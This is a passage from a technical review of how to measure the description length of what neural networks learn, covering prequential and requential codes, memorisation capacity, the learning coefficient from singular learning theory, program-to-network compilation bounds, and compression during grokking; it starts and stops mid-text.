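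Versions of the estimate differ in which loss they subtract. The prequential regret, which Yang and colleagues use, subtracts the final network's loss on the training answers. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the final network's average loss on new test examples, multiplied by the number of training examples, and calls the result the excess description length. An older version, the surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any network of the same design could achieve, which is usually unknown.

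The choice between regret and excess description length matters most when a network memorises. Suppose 1,000 images have random labels from ten classes. The prequential code then needs about 3,320 bits, because the next label is unpredictable. If the network eventually memorises all the labels, its final training loss is zero and the regret is the full 3,320 bits. On new images it can do no better than guess, so the excess description length is about zero. A measure of a theory should ignore random errors, and only the excess description length does. It can even be negative if training has made the network worse at predicting new examples.

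None of these differences is the length of an actual message. The receiver of a prequential message can rebuild the network from it, so the message must in some sense contain a description of the network. But every bit of the message encodes an answer. Subtracting a number from its length does not produce a shorter message from which the network can be rebuilt, which is why Qiu and colleagues call the subtraction a heuristic.

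Yang and colleagues gave the regret a firmer basis. Let X be the training inputs, Y the training answers and θ the trained weights. They proved that, under a certain condition,

expected regret ≥ I(θ; Y given X)

where I is the mutual information, or the number of bits by which knowing the answers reduces uncertainty about the weights. If training has no randomness of its own, this equals the average length of the weights in a code designed for the training procedure, with short codewords for the weights that the procedure produces often. The regret is therefore an upper bound on a genuine description length. The condition is that the trained network must give the training answers at least as high a probability as an ideal observer would. This observer sees the inputs and the weights, and knows how the training procedure works and how likely each possible set of answers was. The condition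 fails for networks that fit their data badly and for some that memorise heavily, and nobody can check it directly for a realistic network.

The theorem is also hard to use as a measure of a learned law, because its code is so well adapted to the training procedure and the source of the data that the law is already built into it. In modular addition, the inputs determine the answers, so Y has no uncertainty once X is known, and the mutual information is zero. It would also be zero for a much more complicated law without noise.

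Yang and colleagues also tested the regret on 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with different depths and training settings. It correlated at 0.92 with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on test and training examples. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights correlated at 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error rate. The regret's correlations were similarly strong for 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, although three networks that had barely fitted their training data had negative regrets.

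These are good results for a quantity that needs no test data, but they are not very surprising. Each block of examples is new to the network when the sender encodes it, so the regret, like the generalisation gap, is a loss on unseen examples minus a loss on training examples. The correlations show that the regret predicts overfitting, but not that it measures the size of the theory the network has learned.

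### Requential coding

Qiu and colleagues devised a code that describes a network without describing its training data exactly. It uses two networks, a student and a teacher. The receiver ends up with the student but never sees the teacher, which usually trains on real data.

1. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of the student, the same training program and the same seed for a random number generator.
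2. The student generates a long list of candidate training batches. Both parties can produce the same list, because they have the same seed.
3. The sender compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the candidates, and picks one by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
4. The sender transmits the position of this batch in the list.
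5. Both parties train their copies of the student on the batch, and the process repeats with the updated student.

If P is the student's distribution and Q the teacher's, each message takes about KL(Q‖P) bits. The reason is that a batch typical of the teacher turns up about once in every 2^KL candidates from the student, and it takes about KL bits to write down a position in a list of that length. More exactly, the expected cost is at most

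KL(Q‖P) + 2 log2(1 + KL(Q‖P)) + 5.21

and the last two terms are negligible for large batches.

Suppose the data consist of two symbols, to which the student gives equal probabilities and the teacher gives probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. Sending a specific sequence of a million symbols with the student's code takes a million bits, but about 189,000 are enough if any sequence typical of the teacher will do. Once the student's probabilities match the teacher's, each further batch takes only a few bits, however noisy the data are. The total therefore leaves out the noise term that inflates the prequential code.

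Nobody transmits networks this way, because searching through 2^KL candidates is impossible when KL is in the thousands. Qiu and colleagues calculate the code length by drawing the batches directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences, which takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. They prove that a message of about this length exists, whether or not anyone can find it.

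They trained transformers with about 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens each, using web text split into characters, web text split into word fragments, and small greyscale images split into pixels. The requential code took one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than the prequential code. For each dataset, the requential code was shorter than 400 million bits, which is the size of the weights when stored at 4 bits each. The prequential code was longer than the uncompressed weights. The heuristic area above the final loss was also much larger than the requential length.

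In a second experiment they varied the number of parameters by about two orders of magnitude, up to 247 million for characters and images and 1 billion for word fragments. The larger the network, the fewer bits it needed to reach the final loss of the smallest one. Qiu and colleagues also trained ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. They used one, two, four and eight networks with 77 million parameters each, and the larger ensembles needed fewer bits to match the loss of a single network. Ranking the models by parameter count would give the opposite order in both cases.

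The experiment shows that larger networks need less information to reach a given loss, but not whether they reach it with a simpler mechanism. It compares a small network at the end of its training with larger ones at the moment they match its loss, and the larger networks get there with fewer examples. They also use more computation, both in training and in decoding the message, and Qiu and colleagues accept that this accounts for part of the reduction. They suggest that a small network might compress further if a larger one helped to encode its training data. With epiplexity, too, a longer time limit can allow a shorter program.

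The code also gave a sensible ranking of datasets. After one pass through 5 billion tokens of each, networks trained on random strings and on simple repeating strings had very short codes, those trained on images had longer ones, and those trained on text had the longest, even though the images had higher entropy. The prequential code gave similar lengths for random strings, images and text. However, the ranking depends on how the data are divided into tokens. Each image token was a single pixel, so 5 billion tokens covered only about 5 million images.

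Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the code describes the student, not the teacher. Measuring an existing network therefore requires training a student to imitate it, and the student can produce nearly the same outputs by a different mechanism. They also acknowledge that the length depends on the choice of teachers. Averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps and periodically restarting the teacher from the student's weights both shortened the code without making the student worse.

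Finally, the code length never falls during training. If a student stores something early and later loses it, the bits remain in the total. This would matter in grokking, where a network memorises its training answers before it learns the rule, and other measures of compressed size rise and then fall.

### Guarantees from short codes

A valid code also gives a guarantee about new data. Suppose the parties fix a code before seeing the data, and a network has length L in that code and was the result of training on n independent examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

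test error ≤ training error + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Few networks have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the training data well by luck. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a network of 10,000 bits has a test error at most 24 percentage points above its training error. For a network of a million bits, the limit is 240 points, which guarantees nothing because two error rates cannot differ by more than 100 points.

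For language models, Qiu and colleagues use a related bound that depends on code bits per training token. With 2 billion characters of web text, the guaranteed test loss fell from 2.18 to 1.99 bits per character as the networks grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. A bound based on 4-bit weights got worse for the larger networks, even generously assuming that rounding the weights did no harm. When networks were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the requential length per parameter fell steadily with size. If this trend continues, the bound on the gap between training and test loss will shrink towards zero.

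The guarantees that Yang and colleagues derive from the prequential regret are much weaker. Their proof adds the number of bits needed to state which examples were in the training set and which in the test set. That number is so large that a network that got every training answer right and every test answer wrong would still satisfy the bounds, however small its regret.

A network with a short code therefore cannot have simply memorised a large part of its data. But we cannot tell from the code's length what the bits describe, and they may describe something other than laws.

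### How many facts a parameter can hold

Morris and colleagues measured how much a network can memorise by training GPT-style transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Every sequence carries exactly 704 bits, and no sequence helps to predict another. If a trained network can encode one of them in 500 bits, it must have stored 204 bits about that sequence. The total of these savings rises as the network is trained on more sequences, and the level at which it stops rising is the network's capacity, which came to about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the parameters at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits held no additional information about the data.

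Other researchers have since repeated the measurement with different material. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) studies adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen network. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) uses facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", with the last item chosen at random. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) uses random 100-bit strings, some of which appear far more often than others.

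| Study | What the network memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | about 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, in adapters | 2.0–3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, larger datasets | 2.04–2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random bit strings | 0.5–1 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from their factual knowledge, and works with a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The figures depend on the training as well as the network. Tan and colleagues found that stopping training after 16,000 steps instead of 256,000 lowered their capacity measurements by 14 to 34 per cent. At roughly equal parameter counts, adapters on a network's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters on its attention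 layers, which combine information from different positions. In one case, adding a single trainable number to rescale the outputs of a frozen random network raised an adapter's capacity from 0.71 to 3.23 bits per parameter.

Memorising can also teach a network something it can reuse to memorise other items. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all their random strings with new ones halfway through training, accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer network could memorise some new strings after seeing them once. When the researchers combined the old feed-forward weights with the new attention weights, the network recalled the old strings at better than chance. Apparently, the feed-forward layers stored most of the string content, while the attention layers had become a reusable aid to memorising. That aid is part of the network's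 learned mechanism, although the data contained no law for it to reflect.

If data follow a law, a smaller network may be enough to learn them. Basareh and colleagues trained networks on facts with symmetric relations, where "A is a sibling of B" implies "B is a sibling of A", and on facts that follow from two others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". Except in the smallest datasets, narrower networks could learn these facts than could learn the same number of random facts. But this advantage appeared only after an extensive search for good training settings. With a more limited search, all the datasets needed networks of the same width. The size of the smallest network that learns a dataset therefore depends partly on how well someone has tuned the training.

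By Song and Ye's formula, memorising half of the division table modulo 113 takes about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits each. The smallest networks that learned to divide correctly had found something more compact than the table, but they had only slightly fewer than 55,000 parameters, even though one can write the rule in a line of code.

A network trained on ordinary text stores facts and laws in the same weights. Morris and colleagues found that networks memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With larger datasets, the networks stored less about each passage and began to learn patterns that also held in new text. The prequential code includes the bits needed to encode every passage, whether or not the network memorises it.

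The excess description length and the requential code deal better with passages that occur only once, but they still count facts that recur. Suppose a dataset repeats 1,000 unrelated facts of 10 bits each, and a network learns each fact the first time it appears. The prequential code needs 10,000 bits for the first appearances and almost none after that. The test data contain the same facts, so the final test loss is near zero and the excess description length is 10,000 bits. A single law that took 10,000 bits to learn would have the same excess description length. A requential code would also count both, because the sender has to transmit whatever the teacher knows and the student does not, whether a rule of grammar or the date of a battle.

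This makes the long codes for text hard to interpret. Qiu and colleagues find code lengths of about 1 bit per parameter for language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and fewer bits per parameter for larger models. Most measured capacities for random data are higher than that, so the networks would have room to store all of this information as unrelated facts. We can't tell from the total what share of it describes grammar or any other general rule.

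Tan and colleagues more directly compare two adapters that learned three-digit addition to the same accuracy. They trained one on worked answers and the other by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model's own answers when they were correct. The first stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples as the second. In a related test, they planted random two-digit secrets in the training data. Training on the answers stored 92 per cent of the secret bits, and reinforcement learning stored none. The two addition adapters were equally accurate, so the difference in their stored bits came from what else they had kept from their training data.

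## What theorems say about network size and program length

A measured code length depends on the compressor and how well it is tuned. Theorems can instead bound the shortest description in a whole class of codes. Some of these bounds are based on how much a network's weights can vary without spoiling its predictions. Others are based on converting programs into networks, and they show that a network with a fairly short description can fit any data that a short program can generate.

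### Why the classical formula fails for networks

In classical MDL, encoding the d parameters of a model fitted to n examples takes about (d/2) log2 n bits. The data determine each parameter only to a precision of about 1/√n, and writing a number to that precision takes (1/2) log2 n bits. With a million examples, this is about 10 bits per parameter.

The classical formula assumes that different parameter settings give different predictions, and that moving away from the best setting raises the loss quadratically in every direction. Statisticians call such models regular. Neural networks are singular, meaning they break these assumptions. For example, rescaling ReLU units can change the weights without changing the predictions. The formula therefore uses bits to encode differences between weights that don't affect the predictions. For a modular adder trained on 2,554 answers, it gives about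 1.3 million bits, more than 70 times the length of the list of answers.

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, covers models of this kind. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used it to extend MDL to them. Their theorem concerns redundancy, the number of extra bits a message takes compared with a code designed for the true distribution of the data. They proved that there is a two-part code with

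redundancy = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded as n grows

Here λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called its multiplicity. In a regular model, λ is d/2 and m is 1, which gives the classical formula. In a singular model, λ is smaller than d/2 and depends on the data as well as the network's design.

### The volume of nearly equivalent weights

The proof constructs the code as follows.

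1. The sender and receiver choose a tolerance ε and agree on a finite list of distributions. Every distribution the network can produce is within ε of one on the list, as measured by the KL divergence.
2. They give each listed distribution a codeword of length log2(total volume of weights / volume of weights that come within ε of it). A distribution that many weight settings can produce gets a short codeword.
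3. They set ε to a constant divided by n. Using a listed distribution in place of the best one then adds only a bounded number of bits over all n examples. A finer list would lengthen the codewords for no benefit, because n examples cannot determine the distribution more precisely than this.
4. A theorem from algebraic geometry gives the volume for small ε as roughly c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1), where c is a constant. Taking the logarithm and substituting for ε gives the formula.

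The learning coefficient λ is therefore the rate at which the volume of good weights shrinks as the tolerance ε tightens. For example, suppose a model has two weights, each between −1 and 1. If the excess loss is w1² + w2², the weights within tolerance fill a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the excess loss is w1²w2², it is zero whenever either weight is zero. The good weights then form a cross along the two axes, with area 4√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ is 1/2 and m is 2.

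The table gives the code lengths for a million examples, with ε = 1/n. It includes a model whose second weight has no effect.

| Excess loss | λ | m | From λ and m alone | From the exact area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 1 | 1 | 19.9 bits | 20.3 bits |
| w1² | 1/2 | 1 | 10.0 bits | 10.0 bits |
| w1²w2² | 1/2 | 2 | 6.2 bits | 7.0 bits |

The cross saves about 13 of the 20 bits. It is even cheaper than having a useless weight, although both weights matter almost everywhere. (The inner logarithm in log log n is natural here. Another base would change only the bounded term.)

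A network that multiplies its input x by w1 and then by w2 has a loss of this form when the correct output is always zero. If the correct output is x instead, the product of the weights has to be 1, so the good weights lie along a smooth curve, and λ is still 1/2 but m is 1. The network therefore has a shorter code for the zero function than for the identity function, whereas the classical formula gives both the same length.

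The theorem assumes that the examples are independent, that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, and that no predicted probability comes too close to zero. It also does not specify the size of the bounded term, which is less than one bit in the two-weight example but unknown for real networks.

### The local learning coefficient

The code in this theorem describes a distribution, so it pools all the weights that produce that distribution, whatever mechanism they implement. The local learning coefficient applies the same volume law to the neighbourhood of one minimum of the loss. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that the overall coefficient is the smallest of the local ones. If two mechanisms compute the same function in different regions of weight space, they can have different local coefficients. The local coefficient is therefore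 a more promising measure of a learned theory than anything computed from the function alone.

The coefficient also has an advantage over the sum of squared weights, because it does not depend on how a ReLU unit's strength is divided between its input and output weights. Rescaling the unit is a smooth, reversible change of coordinates, which cannot change the exponent in the volume law. However, memorised answers do raise the coefficient, because each one restricts the weights further.

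In Bayesian learning, the posterior is the distribution over weights after seeing the data. According to *Patterning* (2026), the coefficient λ determines which algorithm the posterior favours among those with equal loss. When the losses differ, the posterior roughly minimises n × loss + λ log n, where n is the number of examples. Suppose one minimum has a coefficient of 10, and another has a coefficient of 100 but a loss that is lower by 0.001 bits per example. The posterior favours the first until there are about 1.9 million examples, and then favours the second. As with Grünwald's polynomials, the preferred solution can become more complex as data accumulate, even if the law behind the data never changes.

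Ordinary training follows the slope of the loss and does not sample from a posterior. Urdshals and colleagues point out that similar switches occur in ordinary training, but that the well-developed explanations cover only the Bayesian case.

### Tests on Pythia

Nobody can calculate the local learning coefficient of a large language model exactly, so researchers estimate it. Starting from the trained weights w*, they let the weights wander under a noisy version of gradient descent that also pulls them back towards w*. The estimate is

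λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the wandering weights − loss at w*)

where β controls how strongly the loss restrains the wandering. In a regular model each weight adds 1/2 to this estimate whatever its curvature, because weights wander less far in a steeper direction. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing.

Urdshals and colleagues compared such estimates with compressibility in Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout training. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and snapshots between steps 2,000 and 90,000. They rounded each snapshot's weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5, and recorded the number of levels at that point. A larger number means the model is harder to compress.

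Over much of training, the critical number of levels rose linearly with the estimated coefficient. Straight-line fits had an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit, but they excluded some snapshots outside the linear region. These fits used a range of allowed weight values chosen to minimise the damage from rounding. When the range extended to the largest weight instead, the critical number still rose with the coefficient, but straight lines fitted less well.

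The coefficient matched models' tolerance of other kinds of damage less closely. With low-rank factorisation, models with higher coefficients mostly tolerated less compression, but the curve for the largest model levelled off late in training. Models with higher coefficients also mostly tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. The pattern was less clear with noise of a fixed size, perhaps because the weights changed in size during training. Urdshals and colleagues also pruned random attention heads and retrained the rest, but the curves were too irregular for them to compare with the coefficient.

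They explain the link by comparing the volume of one cell of the rounding grid with the volume of the low-loss region. If the two are equal, the number of bits per weight is about

(λ/d) × log2(1/ε)

This argument is informal, since a long thin region can have the same volume as a cell without containing the cell. The formula also predicts that the number of *bits* rises linearly with λ, so the number of levels, which is 2 to the power of the number of bits, should rise exponentially. The experiment's straight lines, however, are for the number of levels. Linear and exponential growth may be hard to tell apart over a limited range, but the experiment does not confirm the formula as stated.

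Both quantities also mostly rise during training, and the critical number of levels gives a similar curve when plotted against the training step. A high correlation within one model is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Comparing different models would be more informative, but the estimates depend on settings such as β in ways that nobody fully understands, so Urdshals and colleagues compare snapshots of a single model measured with the same settings.

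The estimates are also implausibly small in absolute terms. They are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues call such values unrealistic. With a λ of 500 and a trillion examples, λ log2 n is about 20,000 bits, roughly the length of a page of text. A large language model has surely learned more than that. At present the estimates can help rank snapshots, but they don't measure description length.

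### Why a low coefficient is not a short program

The learning coefficient does have one proven connection with programs. The code length that Solomonoff induction gives to data is never greater than the length of the shortest program that could have produced them. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, proved that for suitable models this code length is at most

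n × (loss at the best weights) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

A single program can simulate Bayesian learning for a given model. It picks a random region of weight space, generates data from the region's centre, and narrows the region as it generates more. By the t-th example the region is so small that using its centre changes the log-probability by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6 nats, or about 2.4 bits, however much data there is. The rest of the constant is mainly the length of a description of the network's design and the prior over its weights, which might be thousands of bits but does not grow with the data.

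The inequality guarantees a short code for the data when the coefficient is low, but a high coefficient does not rule out a much shorter program of another kind. For example, a network might need thousands of finely tuned weights to add modulo 113, even though a one-line program can do the same.

Daniel Murfet has also argued that the learning coefficient measures something other than brevity. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, develop the argument formally for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads another machine's code from a tape and simulates it. They let the computer misread each symbol of the code with some small probability. These probabilities vary continuously, so they can serve as the weights of a statistical model, and an ordinary program is the point where they are all zero. The learning coefficient at this point depends on how the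 program's output changes when symbols are misread.

Suppose misreading a certain symbol always makes the answer wrong, and this happens with probability q. The excess loss is then roughly proportional to q². With a tolerance of ε, q can be as large as about √ε, so the symbol adds 1/2 to the coefficient. Now suppose the program runs the calculation three times and takes a majority vote. The answer is wrong only if at least two runs go wrong, which has probability about 3q². The excess loss is now proportional to q⁴, so q can be as large as about ε^(1/4), and the symbol adds at most 1/4.

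Adding the vote makes the program longer but may lower its coefficient. For example, a program of 1,000 two-valued symbols that all affect the output independently has a coefficient of 500. If the instructions for the vote take 100 unprotected symbols, the new coefficient is at most 1,000/4 + 100/2 = 300. The program is then 10 per cent longer, but its coefficient is at least 40 per cent lower.

A coefficient of half the number of symbols is probably unusual even without such protection. Murfet and Troiani show that the loss around a program is quadratic in every direction only if each symbol influences the output in an independent way, and they argue that typical programs are far from this. For example, if two symbols always have the same effect on the output, errors in one can't be distinguished from errors in the other, so the pair counts as fewer than two parameters.

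Because of this sensitivity, two programs that compute the same function can have different coefficients, and a Bayesian learner can prefer one to the other. That is appropriate for a measure of mechanisms, but it makes the coefficient a poor measure of a theory's length. Stating a law three times and checking the copies against each other can guard against errors, but it does not make the law simpler. It is also unknown whether neural network training, as distinct from Bayesian learning, favours mechanisms that tolerate errors.

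### Turning short programs into networks

Compiling programs into weights connects the two kinds of length more directly. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) does this for a small programming language with whole-number variables, addition, comparisons, if-statements and for-loops. Each simple statement becomes one or two layers of a ReLU network. A loop becomes a block of layers repeated for the maximum number of times the loop could run, with a switch that makes any extra repetitions have no effect.

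They measure these networks with a code that can write a repeated block once, followed by the number of repetitions. For a program with L statements and V variables, whose values never exceed B, they proved that the network's description length is at most

c × L³ × V² × log2 B

where c is a constant they do not calculate. The bound comes from counting. There are at most 8L distinct layers, each has on the order of L²V² weights, and each weight takes on the order of log2 B symbols to write.

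Among the networks that fit the training data perfectly, the one with the shortest description has an average error rate on new examples of at most a constant times L³V² ln B / n. This follows from the same reasoning that gives guarantees for other short codes. The guarantee holds even if the program is unknown, as long as a short one exists.

One of their examples is a program that tests whether a number up to N is prime by trying every product of two smaller numbers. It has 11 statements (L), 9 variables (V) and values up to N², so L³V² is about 108,000. For N = 1,000,000, the bound on the description is 4.3 million symbols even if c is 1, while a table with one bit per number takes only a million bits. The table stays shorter than the bound until N is nearly 5 million. The bound on the error rate gives no information until there are about 3 million training examples, which is three times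 as many as there are numbers to test.

Chatterjee and Sudijono expect a tighter analysis to improve the bound, since most weights in their networks are zero. As it stands, the theorem shows how the length grows with N, but not what the length would be for a network of realistic size. The network is also unrealistically deep. The program has three nested loops, so even for numbers up to 1,000 the compiled version has over 10^18 layers.

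The theorem is about the best possible weights, and the only general way to find them is brute-force search. Chatterjee and Sudijono say that the theorem does not apply to networks trained by gradient methods. It also does not imply that the shortest network works like the program. For example, if every number in the training set is composite, the shortest network always outputs "not prime".

Another limitation is that description length in Chatterjee and Sudijono's code includes both the rule and any wrong answers in the training data, as Kolmogorov complexity does. A network has to contain the wrong answers to fit them perfectly, so they add a few layers for each one. Their bound on the description length therefore grows in proportion to the number of wrong answers.

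### Codes that approach the shortest program

Shaw and colleagues set out to find a code for transformers that works about as well as any other code on every dataset. They call a two-part code universal if its shortest message exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. The length of that message is, up to a constant, the smallest value of

K(f) + log2(1/p(answers given inputs, f))

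over all computable functions f that assign probabilities to answers. A single transformer cannot achieve this, because it has a fixed number of layers and a limited context. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a sequence of ever larger transformers, and proved that there are codes whose shortest messages approach this ideal as the limits on time and memory increase.

The construction stores the program in a series of adjustable vectors placed before the input, like a prompt. The other weights form an interpreter that runs the program, and more layers allow more steps. The code assigns short descriptions to weights that represent short programs. The interpreter has a fixed size, so it contributes only to the constant.

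The size of a program's description depends heavily on where the network stores it. For a program of z bits and a memory limit of R, Shaw and colleagues calculated that a practical method needs about z + log2 R bits, up to a constant. The method rounds the weights, uses the same weights in every layer, and fits the length of the prompt to the program. If the prompt length isn't fitted to the program, the bound grows with R even if the program stays short, and if the layers don't share weights, it also grows with the time limit. Storing the program in the feed-forward weights instead of the prompt takes a number of bits proportional to z² in their construction. These bounds are for particular constructions, so a more efficient layout might need fewer bits. But they show that a general-purpose compressor could give a large size to a network that contains a small program.

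Shaw and colleagues accept that the unknown constant becomes negligible only for complex datasets. As a rough illustration, the hand-set weights of their parity network take about 870 bits, whereas a Python expression such as "sum(s)%2" takes 64 bits plus the constant for the language. An overhead of 800 bits is more than ten times the length of that expression, though it would hardly matter for a language model.

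Training is a larger obstacle than the constant. In the earlier comparison, training from random weights produced a description thousands of times longer than the hand-set one. The training objective was the quantity that the theorem is about, so the failure lies with the optimiser. Shaw and colleagues found the same problem when they trained a much smaller network to copy its input. In the hand-set solution, the weights cluster tightly around several values, but during training from random weights, the code's clusters merged into a single broad one and the network did not recover.

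### Weight norm and program length

Standard training has no term for description length, but it often includes weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. This favours networks with a small weight norm, usually measured by the sum of the squared weights. Musat proved that for one class of networks, the smallest norm that can compute a function is closely tied to the function's Kolmogorov complexity:

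(smallest norm) / δ^p ≈ K(f) / log2 K(f)

The networks are transformers that apply the same block of layers repeatedly, with no limit on repetitions or memory, and their weights must be multiples of a fixed step δ. The norm is the sum of the p-th powers of the weights' absolute values, so p = 2 gives the sum of squares. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

On such a grid, each non-zero weight adds at least δ^p to the norm, so a small norm means few non-zero weights. A program can reproduce the network by listing these weights and their positions. With k non-zero weights, each position takes about log2 k bits, so the program is about k log2 k bits long. To turn a program into a network, Musat stores the program in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries in a large table of weights. Each non-zero entry can carry many bits because there are many places to put it. The rest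 of the network reads the pattern and runs the program.

By this formula, a program of a million bits needs about 50,000 non-zero weights. The construction in the proof uses about 376,000, and it comes within a factor of two of the formula only for programs longer than about 10^13 bits. For programs shorter than 65,536 bits, it fails because its table has fewer entries than the program has bits. A better construction might well exist, but for now the theorem cannot be used to compare the norm of a modular adder with the length of its 72-bit rule.

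The part of the proof that turns weights into a program is more useful, because it applies to any weights, not only those with the smallest norm. If a trained network of this kind has a small norm, its function must have a fairly short program. A large norm doesn't imply that the function needs a long program, since another network may compute the same function with smaller weights.

Musat also shows that, in the limit of very complex tasks, minimising the loss plus a penalty on the weight norm compresses data almost as well as minimising the loss plus program length. This holds only at the true minimum and with the right penalty strength, which depends on the length of the best description. The theorem does not cover the training process, and most current networks run through their layers only once. For networks without loops, Musat cites work by Jacot that relates the weight norm to the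 size of a logic circuit. Circuit size differs from program length because a program can use a loop to repeat a step, while a circuit must include each repetition separately.

### Weight norm and logical formulas

The match is more exact for a simpler kind of network, though it uses a different notion of length. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studies fully connected networks with discrete weights that compute true-or-false functions. He proves that their architectures correspond one to one to formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are lists of "and" conditions joined by "or". For example, XOR is "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". The smallest weight norm with which a network can compute a function corresponds to the length of the function's shortest such formula, so the result involves no interpreter whose length would have to be included in a constant.

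Mingard also found that weight decay, a standard training method, acts as a penalty on the length of the formula. It pushed his small networks towards the shortest formulas and made them considerably better at predicting new cases. This preference for short descriptions is in addition to the tendency of random networks to compute simple functions.

But the shortest formula can be far longer than the shortest program. In disjunctive normal form, the parity function, which checks whether the input contains an odd number of 1s, takes 512 conditions with 10 variables each for a 10-bit input, and every additional bit doubles the number of conditions. A program can compute parity with a loop, and its length hardly changes as the input grows. Parity is about as complex as a function can be by the measure that weight decay penalises in these networks.

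## How description length changes during training and grokking

Theorems about the best possible weights don't establish which weights training finds. Measuring one network repeatedly while it trains is more direct. Grokking suits this because the network first memorises its training answers and later follows the rule, while its parameter count and training data stay the same.

### A network that memorises first

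*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described the effect in networks trained on small datasets generated by algorithms, such as tables of modular arithmetic. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from chance to perfect, which took more training when the training set was smaller. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) measures the delay as the time taken to generalise divided by the time taken to fit the training set. In one run on addition modulo 31, a network memorised the training set by about step 200 and generalised by about step 7,600, a ratio of 38.

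For addition modulo 113 with 2,554 training questions, a network that has only memorised holds about 17,400 bits of answers. The rule takes a few hundred bits, plus the bits needed to describe addition. A measure of everything the network has stored should therefore fall when the rule replaces the answers. Nanda and colleagues found that the mechanism for the rule forms gradually while the memorised answers are still in place, so the measure might rise a little further before it falls.

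By the tests set out earlier, a measure of the theory alone should instead stay near zero after memorisation and rise during grokking. A fall in description length is evidence that the network no longer stores the memorised answers. It is weak evidence of how complex the remaining theory is, unless the description length after the fall is close to the length of the theory.

### Compressing a network while it groks

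DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. They used 20 per cent of the questions for addition and multiplication, with one-layer networks, and 30 per cent for subtraction and division, with two-layer networks. To avoid encoding random detail left over from the initial weights, they allowed the compressed network to differ slightly from the original:

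complexity of θ = min { K(θ') : |loss(θ') − loss(θ)| < ε }

Here θ is the trained weights, θ' is a simplified version of them, and ε is the largest change allowed in the training loss. They found an upper bound on this quantity as follows.

1. Write each table of weights as a sum of simple patterns of different strengths, and keep the strongest patterns until they make up a share τ of the total strength. Leave the table alone if this would not save any numbers.
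2. Round the remaining numbers to multiples of a step Δ.
3. Measure the training loss, and reject the result if the loss has changed by ε or more.
4. Compress the result with bzip2, a standard file compressor, and record its size.
5. Repeat with other values of τ and Δ, using a search method that learns from earlier attempts, and keep the smallest size.

The main experiments used a generous tolerance, ε = 1. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the simplified version of a nearly perfect network may give the right answers a typical probability of only 37 per cent. Other tolerances changed the sizes but not the overall pattern.

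In regularised networks, whose training discouraged complex weights, the compressed size rose during memorisation and fell as the networks generalised. Networks trained without regularisation never generalised, and their compressed size mostly stayed high.

However, the pattern depends on the compressor. With bzip2 alone, the compressed size hardly changed during training, apart from small dips near generalisation. Rounding without the low-rank step gave sizes about twice as large. It also did not show the rise and fall in networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction, although those networks grokked too.

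The compressed networks were also still very large. DeMoss and colleagues report compression 30 to 40 times better than naive methods. If bzip2 alone leaves the one-layer network's file near its original 7 million bits, a 40-fold improvement would reduce it to about 180,000 bits, which is ten times the length of the training answers and twice the length of the complete answer table. The fall in description length may well show that the network no longer stores its memorised answers, but the compressed network is still far longer than any reasonable statement of the rule.

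For the same reason, none of the networks had a short enough description to give a useful guarantee about new data. Under the earlier formula for short codes, a network trained on 2,554 examples would need a description shorter than about 7,400 bits for the guarantee to rule anything out.

There is also some circularity in the comparison of training methods. Besides weight decay, DeMoss and colleagues added noise to the weights during training and penalised a quantity called spectral entropy:

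H = sum over patterns of s × log(1/s)

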